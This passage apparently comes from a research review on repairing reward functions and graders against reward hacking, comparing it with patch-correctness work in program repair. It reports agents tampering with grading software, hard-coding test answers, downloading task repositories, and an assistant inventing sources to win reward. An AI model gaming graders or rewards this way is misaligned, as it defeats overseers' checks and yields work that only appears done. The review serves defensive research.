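| Isolation and repair loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

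Isolation alone was far more effective against the published exploits than up to 15 rounds of repair without isolation. Most of those exploits tampered with software the grader relied on. Isolation put that software out of reach, while the repairs had to block one form of tampering after another.

The last column shows the attacks that isolation doesn't stop. An attacker who can read the grader's code doesn't need to tamper with it, because they can write a submission to satisfy exactly what the code checks. Only the repairs made much difference to these attacks, and most still succeeded. A policy in training usually can't read the grader, but it may learn a good deal about it from thousands of rewards.

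Repeated repair also did better than a single repair based on up to 15 collected exploits, because some weaknesses appeared only after a patch. In one task, the isolation step still copied the agent's whole project folder, including tests the agent could have replaced. The fixer restricted the copy to a single file and added its own tests. The hacker then attacked a comparison function that those tests imported from a shared library, and after that the function the fixer wrote to replace it.

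The grader from the single repair still contained the borrowed function. With access to the code, Opus 5 beat that grader in all three attempts, but it failed in all three against the grader from the full loop.

Each round of patching helped less than the one before, as with repeated repairs to learned reward models. The success rate for attackers with code access fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, but only to 63.1% over the next thirteen.

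Structural measures also reduce cheating by agents that were not told to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models long tasks that offered shortcuts. Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the grading files, restricting file access, verifying each step and randomizing intermediate outputs. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grading boundary was the most effective single measure and cut exploits by 41.5%. However, Thaman identified exploits with a fixed set of rules, so the count could miss new kinds. The models are also older ones, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

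None of these experiments trained a policy against a hardened grader. They measure what finished models find in a few attempts, which may be much less than a long training run would find.

### Tests that check too little

An isolated grader can still require too little of a solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most thorough repairs of a benchmark so far. The project repaired or retired 480 of 731 coding tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the faults that automated audits had flagged. Grading now takes place in a clean container, and agents no longer have internet access, which Claude Opus 5 had used to download the task's own code repository in 25 of 642 runs.

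People also took over the solver's role for the flagged tasks. When an engineer had changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution wrote a new solution from the revised instructions alone. The change went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This guards well against tests that require something the instructions never mention, but not against tests that incorrect solutions can pass. The engineers did not write new tests, and they discarded 33 tasks because the existing ones were insufficient.

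*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* attacked 100 of the remaining 642 tasks and found exploits on 23 of them. One submission was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments that the tests tried. Both are ordinary overfitting patches that didn't tamper with anything. The cause is the tests themselves, so isolation would not prevent these exploits.

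For some tasks, no change to the grader would help. Zhong and colleagues mention one in which the agent must overwrite a file repeatedly so that nobody can recover it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so a grader running there can't check whether the agent overwrote the file.

### Who certifies the patch

The usual remedy for weak tests is to add more, and language models can write them easily. The audit of training environments examined whether a model can also judge if the new tests work. For eight coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified with confirmed exploits, one model wrote tests to block the exploits, and a model acting as judge decided whether the tests would succeed. The judge accepted seven of the eight repairs, but running the tests confirmed only one.

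A test repairs a grader only if the correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it. Across four versions of the procedure, the judge ruled 92 times that a test would block the exploit it targeted, and 61 of these rulings could be checked by running the code. The judge was right in 31 of them. In another 14, the correct solution failed the test, so adding the test would have caused a regression. In the remaining 16, the exploit passed the new test too.

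The same audit found that most tests written by models fail on the correct solution. Even after those tests were discarded, the judge was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that could be settled. Eight tasks from one benchmark are a small sample, and newer models may judge better. But the audit's history supports the warning. Its first version, from June 2026, relied on the judge and reported that nine of 11 tasks were repaired. The author found the error only by running the tests for a later version.

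Supposed exploits need the same check. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked the tasks without seeing the official fix, 31% of the supposed exploits that passed the tests were that fix. A developer who patched the grader to block one of those fixes would have made it reject the right answer.

Repairs can succeed when the reward depends on running the code. In the data used to train an open coding agent, the audit found 324 wrong solutions that tests had rewarded. For 290 of them, it produced a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong solution fails. This shows that each patch blocks one known exploit and accepts one known solution. A new attack is needed to check whether the patch blocks other exploits, and a new solver to check whether it accepts other honest solutions.

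## How to judge whether a patch is correct

Patch-correctness assessment is the branch of program-repair research that tries to separate correct patches from overfitting ones. An assessment method can fail by accepting an overfitting patch or by rejecting a correct one. Rejecting a correct patch can leave the bug unfixed, because a repair tool often finds only one correct patch for it. Each method has a counterpart for reward functions, but developers have tried only some of these counterparts.

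### Held-out tests and held-out comparisons

The simplest method is to run the patched program on tests that the repair tool was not given, as Smith and colleagues did with their second test suite. Running the tests takes little effort, but someone has to write them, and a wrong patch can still pass them.

A correct patch can also fail its tests. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) measures how often this happens without running anything. Language models often reproduce the developer's own fix word for word, and such a copy should pass. In one large archive of test results, on bugs where both GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had produced copies, 33.5% of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failures, against 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. A researcher who trusted the archive would therefore have underrated GPT-4. Such errors can come from flaky tests, broken builds or mismatches between a patch and the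 test software.

For a learned reward, the counterpart is the reward model's ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons, which requires only the extra judgements to measure. But this check can miss the faults that matter. Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model kept nearly the same accuracy and still led to new exploits.

Held-out accuracy can miss a rare exploit. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains an exploit that the reward model badly overrates, and the model ranks 80% of other pairs correctly. About two comparisons in a thousand include such an answer. Even if the model gets all of these wrong, its accuracy falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. With 2,000 held-out comparisons, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the drop would be too small to detect. Training then makes the exploit common, because it scores higher than anything else. *Reinforcement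 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, states the general requirement that a reward model be reliable for the outputs that optimization will lead to, as well as for those that people have already labelled.

Accuracy does carry some information. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, fitted ten reward models to the same comparisons after reversing a different share of the judgements for each. Every model took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. For each proxy, they calculated how much of the possible improvement training achieved:

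(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)) / (J(π*, R) − J(π₀, R))

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the proxy, and π* is a policy trained the same way on the true reward R. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and 0.75 when the proxy was used only to pick the best of several answers.

Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems a little harsh given these coefficients, but proxies with similar accuracy did lead to quite different policies. The experiment may also overstate how well accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy, because reversing judgements at random spreads errors over all kinds of answers, while an exploit is an error concentrated in one kind.

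The relationship is looser for real reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. The policies did significantly worse when the reward model was built on a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. A benchmark score can't show either mismatch because it doesn't depend on the policy.

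*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training scores only the policy's own answers, so a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers may mislead. Yet when Wen and colleagues drew the test answers from the model they were about to train, the correlation rose only slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for picking the best answer. Those answers came from the model before training, though, and exploits mostly become common later. For PPO, the most informative comparisons were between a very good answer and a middling one, the distinction that matters once the policy has improved.

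Developers can also hold back a whole reward model and use it to score the trained policy. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained to be harmless refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals highly, but a held-out reward model penalized them. This check takes few resources, but it only works if the two reward models don't have the same fault.

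### Generated tests and generated exploits

Test generators can supply far more tests than people would write. Two such tools for Java are Randoop, which strings together random method calls, and EvoSuite, which evolves its tests to run as much of the code as possible. Neither has information about what the program should do, so each records what some version of the program does and uses that as the expected output. The choice of version therefore determines which faults the tests can catch.

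A developer with an unfixed bug has only the faulty version of the program from which to generate tests. Yu and colleagues built a method that generates tests from this version and discards any that contradict the tests people wrote, since the discarded tests probably pass only when the bug is present. The remaining tests reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs where the original patch had caused them, but did very little to help with incomplete fixes.

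Researchers evaluating a repair tool can use the developer's fix instead. Ye and colleagues generated about 4.5 million tests from such fixes and ran them on 638 patches from 14 repair tools. They counted a patch as overfitting if it behaved differently from the fix on any test. This method caught 274 of the 381 patches that people had labelled as overfitting (72%) and wrongly rejected 6 of the 257 correct ones (2.3%). In some of the six cases, a test used inputs that the program isn't meant to receive. In others, the developer's fix was imperfect or differed from the patch only by an optimization.

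Generating the tests took more than 87% of the time. Tests from an earlier study required no generation time and still caught 57% of the overfitting patches.

Generated exploits serve the same purpose for rewards, and several groups tried them in 2026. They need no expected output if the attacker builds them in a way that guarantees they are bad, as Shihab and Afrin did by starting from maths solutions with wrong answers. Most tasks don't allow this, so someone has to judge what the attack produces. A language model may not be good enough for this. In the audit of coding environments, a judge model accepted seven repairs, but running the tests confirmed only one of them.

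### Comparing behaviour before and after the patch

A patch can also give itself away by how it changes the program's behaviour. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, start from the observation that a correct patch should hardly change what happens in tests that already passed, but should change what happens in tests that failed. Their method, PATCH-SIM, records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch. The distance between two sequences is

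1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer sequence)

where a common subsequence is what remains after deleting items from both until they match. If a test ran statements 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 before the patch and 1, 2, 5 after it, the common part has length 3 and the distance is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

The method rejects a patch that changes any passing test's execution by 0.25 or more, or by at least the average change across the failing tests. It also generates new inputs to cover more situations. These have no expected outputs, so the method treats each one as passing or failing based on the existing test that follows the most similar path through the code.

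One of the patches it judges comes from a Java version of Kali, the tool that can only remove functionality. A charting program crashed when asked to draw a chart without data. The patch made the drawing function return immediately, so it never drew anything. The tests all passed because they checked only for crashes. But a test that had previously drawn a chart now skipped the whole function, and that change was large enough to show that the patch was wrong.

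PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 incorrect patches and none of 29 correct ones, but it wrongly rejected 16 (8%) of 194 fixes written by developers. In ten of those 16, the program behaved almost as before but reached the same result through different statements. Most patches took five to ten minutes to assess.

Later results were much worse. In Song and Oh (2025), *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, PATCH-SIM rejected 197 of 589 correct patches from ten repair tools, but only 223 of 1,348 incorrect ones. Song and Oh were testing it as a rival to their own method, which may partly explain the drop. Other plausible reasons are that the 2018 experiment left out two projects for which Randoop could not generate tests, and that the newer tools make more varied edits, as human developers do.

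PATCH-SIM treats passing and failing tests differently, which matters because a correct patch has to change behaviour on the inputs that the program gets wrong. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, tried a simpler rule, choosing the plausible patch that failed the fewest tests generated from the faulty program. This rule counts the necessary changes against a patch, and it had little effect on whether the chosen patch was correct.

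The equivalent check for reward functions is to store examples of good behaviour and confirm that the patch doesn't lower their reward. Malomgré and Simoens's regression test uses demonstrated states, and Zeng and colleagues use honest solutions. These checks protect only stored behaviour, so the regression test did not prevent the damage in the Swimmer experiment. They can also reject a correct patch if a stored example contains the fault, because a correct fix should lower that example's reward.

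Nobody seems to have applied PATCH-SIM's full rule to a reward. There, the rule would reject a patch that changes the ranking of good behaviours more than the ranking of known exploits. Comparing rankings is safer than comparing raw scores, because adding a constant to every score leaves the best policy unchanged in tasks that score each complete answer once.

### Classifiers that inspect the patch

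Other methods use the code itself to predict whether a patch is correct. Song and Oh's PRISM analyses the faulty and patched programs without running them and records what the patch changed. It looks for 66 features, such as whether the patch removes a possible crash, leaves a variable unused or makes a function always return the same value. From labelled patches, it learns a logical formula that describes correct ones. The formula is chosen to reject as many incorrect patches as possible while still accepting a set share of the correct patches in the training data, here 90%.

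The features correspond to recognizable mistakes. One incorrect patch changed a function that adds a point (x, y) to a chart so that it added (y, y) instead. PRISM rejected the patch because the function no longer used x. Of the patches it classified as incorrect, 37% left a previously used variable unused, and 18% stopped the program from raising an error that the developers intended.

Song and Oh applied PRISM to the patches from the ten repair tools. It removed 329 of the 1,348 incorrect patches and 7 of the 589 correct ones. A tool's first remaining patch was correct in 185 cases, up from 176 before filtering, and people had to review 12% fewer patches before reaching a correct one. The three rival methods lost between 24 and 118 of the cases in which the first patch was correct. The comparison favours PRISM somewhat, because Song and Oh chose the 90% setting as the one that filtered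 most without reducing the number of fixes. In a separate test at the same setting, PRISM caught only 34% of incorrect patches.

Its analysis takes about a minute per patch, plus about two minutes to compile the program and run its tests, which a repair tool has to do anyway.

Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, asked whether such detectors save developers any work. They tested six, though not PRISM, on patches that repair tools had produced under equal conditions, without adding correct patches to balance the data. One detector crashed on about half of the main collection. Here are four of the others on that collection, in which 16% of patches were correct:

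| Detector | How it judges | Correct patches kept | Overfitting patches caught | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidator | Runs the program | 92% | 35% | 186 |
| Yang et al. | How natural the code looks | 54% | 49% | 7 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Language model | 45% | 87% | 8 |
| Tian et al. | Model trained on labelled patches | 27% | 71% | 0.9 |

Correct patches are so rare that 60% of the patches LLM4PatchCorrect accepts are wrong, even though it seems good at catching bad ones. It also rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs that had at least one.

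Williams and colleagues then compared the detectors with a developer who reads patches in random order. If K of N patches are correct, the chance of finding at least one among n random picks is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. With four correct patches out of ten, five picks succeed 97.6% of the time. The researchers counted how many random picks it takes to reach 95%, and how many patches a developer might have to read after using each detector. Random reading did at least as well on 71% to 96% of the 45 bugs, depending on the detector.

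These percentages overstate how badly the detectors did. For 16 of the bugs, every patch was correct, so no detector could beat random reading. Random reading matched or beat the detectors on 55% to 93% of the other 29. The count for a detector also assumes that the developer reads every bad patch it kept before reaching a good one, while the count for random reading includes a 5% allowance for bad luck. Even so, the detectors offer little when a bug has only a few patches. For more than half of the bugs, three random picks gave at least an 85% chance of finding a correct patch.

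No comparable classifier for reward patches seems to exist. Training one would take hundreds of reward patches with known outcomes, and finding each outcome means training a policy. A few fixed rules might still be useful. For example, a check for functions that always return the same value could be adapted to catch patched graders that reject everything, like the one Zhong and colleagues' loop produced.

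If someone builds a reward-patch classifier, they should compare it with random choice too. A developer with three candidate patches could train on one picked at random, then try another if the result is bad. But a training run takes far more time and compute than reading a few lines of code, so even a mediocre classifier might be worth using.

### Human review

Researchers often judge whether a patch is correct by reading it and comparing it with the developer's fix. This can confirm a patch that is written differently from the fix but does the same thing. Reading patches this way is slow, and one experiment that Ye and colleagues mention produced more than 66,000 plausible patches.

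People also misjudge patches and disagree about them. Ye and colleagues' generated tests exposed ten overfitting patches that the developers of repair tools had labelled correct. These developers were judging their own tools, which may have biased them. Three tools also produced the same patch for a bug in a charting library. One tool's team called it correct, another called it overfitting, and the third could not decide. Independent reviewers called it overfitting. After discussing it by email with Ye and colleagues, the second and third teams agreed that it was correct.

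A precise rule may make reviews more consistent. Nafis and a second reviewer accepted a patch only if it behaved like the developer's fix on every input that could reach the changed code. They worked separately and agreed on all 104 patches.

Reward patches are harder to review because there is no official fix to compare them with. People can read a new term in a formula, a new line in a rubric or a change to a grader, as the engineers on SWE-Bench Pro V2 did. If the correction consists of a neural network's weights, which people can't read, they can look at the outputs whose scores it changed most or judge the behaviour of a policy trained on the corrected reward.

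### Training a new policy from scratch

The most direct way to check a reward is to freeze it, train a new policy on it from a random start, and see what the policy does. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues argued for this test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), when most researchers evaluated only the policy that had trained alongside the reward. That policy can behave well even if the reward is faulty, because the reward only had to guide it from what it was already doing at each stage of training.

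They tested this in HalfCheetah, one of the simulated robots. Simulated overseers compared short clips of a policy, which kept training on the reward fitted to their choices. The researchers kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the policy trained between rounds, so its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. With more training, the original policy got better, but new policies trained on the finished reward got worse.

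McKinney and colleagues suggest that when the original policy trained for longer, most of the clips showed it doing well, so the reward model had little evidence about poor behaviour or how to improve on it. That would explain why the reward was a bad guide for a new policy, which starts out behaving poorly.

Another kind of failure occurred in a simpler environment, where two rooms are joined by a doorway and the agent should stay in the inner one. The original policy mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and the neural network accidentally gave some places there a high reward. Some new policies went to these places and got almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward networks instead of using one, the accidental rewards shrank, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging had hardly changed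 the original policy's behaviour, so a developer who looked only at that policy would have seen no reason to prefer the averaged reward.

These tasks were small, and the HalfCheetah effect did not appear in the simplest environments. Also, not every developer needs a reward that can train new policies. McKinney and colleagues note that someone who only wants a working policy for the same environment can keep the original policy and discard the reward.

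The check is now more common. Baldo and colleagues used it on their retrained reward model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it on three of their repaired rewards. All three repairs worked at first, but much longer training degraded the glucose policy. The check requires at least one full training run, preferably several with different random starts, and someone still has to judge the resulting policies without relying on the patched reward.

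### What testing can't settle

Tests can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is right, no matter how many it passes. Nafis used a small example to work out what this means for comparing repair methods.

Methods A and B each choose one patch for each of four bugs:

- On bug 1, A's patch matches the developer's fix and B's patch fails a test.
- On bug 2, both choose the same patch.
- On bug 3, A's patch passes every test but nobody has reviewed it, and B's patch fails.
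- On bug 4, A's patch fails, and B's patch passes every test but nobody has reviewed it.

Let a be 1 if A's unreviewed patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define b in the same way for B's. The difference between the methods' success rates is then

A − B = (1 + a − b) / 4

The difference could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percentage points, so the comparison is undecided. If a new test shows that B's unreviewed patch is wrong, b is 0 and A wins by at least 25 points. If the test instead shows that A's unreviewed patch is wrong, the methods could still tie.

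Without bug 1, the difference becomes (a − b) / 3. Tests can only set a or b to 0, by showing that a patch is incorrect. If they set both to 0, the methods tie. If they set only one to 0, a tie is still possible because the other patch may also be incorrect. Establishing a winner therefore requires showing that one of the patches is correct, which tests can't do.

The general result, which Nafis calls the refutation limit, is about the difference between two methods when every unknown patch counts as wrong. More testing narrows the range of possible differences towards this value, so if it is zero, testing alone can never decide between the methods. Researchers can calculate this difference before running any tests.

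Nafis skipped this calculation and ran three rounds of tests to compare a learned way of choosing patches with the output of the best single model. The tests took 34.7 hours of computing and did not settle the comparison. The calculated value was zero, so they could not have settled it. Rerunning copies of the developer's fix that the archive had wrongly recorded as failures took 0.8 hours and settled it by showing that some patches were correct.

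Nafis writes only about programs, but the same reasoning applies to attacks on rewards. A successful attack shows that a patched reward still has an exploit, while a failed one shows only that this attacker didn't find an exploit with that much effort. If 300 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the attacker's success rate is below about 1%. But if the true rate is one in 10,000, all 300 attempts will fail 97% of the time. A training run that samples a million outputs and hits the exploit at that same rate will find it about 100 times, and can reinforce it each time.

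The limit also affects comparisons between methods of repairing rewards. If all the evidence comes from attacks, no patch is known to be correct. The value that Nafis calculates is therefore zero, and further attacks cannot show that one method produces more correct patches than another. In a simulation, researchers can avoid this problem because they know the true reward.

Outside simulations, developers can partly check a patch by training a policy on the patched reward, which program tests don't allow. If competent people judge a fair sample of the policy's behaviour favourably, that is evidence for the patch. The evidence applies only to that starting policy, algorithm and length of training, and a sample can miss rare but serious failures. It also can't show that the policy is close to the best available, because nobody knows how good the best one would be.

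### Assessing one patch

In a hypothetical example, a company trains an assistant to answer questions about home repairs. Its reward model overrates answers that cite sources, even when the sources don't exist, and the assistant has learned to make them up. Overseers judge 1,500 pairs of answers, each with at least one invented source. The developers fit a correction to these judgements and add it to the reward. The patched reward agrees with nearly all of the judgements, so the patch is plausible.

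The developers first test the patch on 2,000 ordinary held-out comparisons, where accuracy is 79% both before and after. This rules out widespread damage, but it is almost no evidence that the fault is fixed, since very few of these answers contain invented sources. They therefore collect 200 more comparisons that contain invented sources, all about plumbing, a topic the patch data left out. Accuracy on these rises from 38% to 93%. The correction carries over to a new topic, though it might still miss other ways of faking authority.

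The developers next check protected behaviour, using 400 pairs in which overseers preferred an answer with genuine sources to one without any. The old reward ranked 95% of these pairs correctly, but the patched one ranks only 70% correctly. The ordinary comparisons did not reveal this regression because few of their answers cite anything. After the developers add 500 new pairs with genuine sources and refit the correction, the figure rises to 94%. They also rerun the earlier comparisons because the patch has changed. They still have not checked good behaviour that appears in none of these pairs, such as advising someone to call an electrician.

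Reviewers can't read the correction itself, so they read the 50 answers whose scores it lowered most. Three of them contain genuine part numbers, which the correction apparently treats like invented references. The developers add examples with genuine part numbers too. By reading 50 answers, reviewers can find a common side effect but could easily miss a rare one.

For the attack, a language model takes correct answers and changes one step in each so that the repair would fail. It then tries to rewrite each answer to score higher than the original. The changed step guarantees that the answer is bad, so nobody has to judge it. Of 300 attempts, 11 succeed, all by quoting experts who don't exist, so the patch was incomplete. The developers extend it, repeat the earlier checks and attack again, and all 300 attempts fail. That puts this attacker's success rate below about 1%. The result doesn't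 rule out exploits that the attacker would rarely try, or faults that don't involve a wrong step, such as padding a correct answer.

Finally, the developers train three new policies on the patched reward for the usual number of steps, starting from the model as it was before it learned to invent sources. Experienced tradespeople compare 300 of the new answers with answers from an older assistant that the company considers acceptable, without being told which is which. They prefer the new answers 64% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points. They also judge answers from halfway through training and find the later ones better. If the later answers had been worse while the reward kept rising, it would probably have meant that the policies had found another exploit.

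These results support using the patched reward with this model for training runs of this length. If the company wants to train for twice as long or switch to a more capable model, it needs to repeat the attack and have people judge the new policies.
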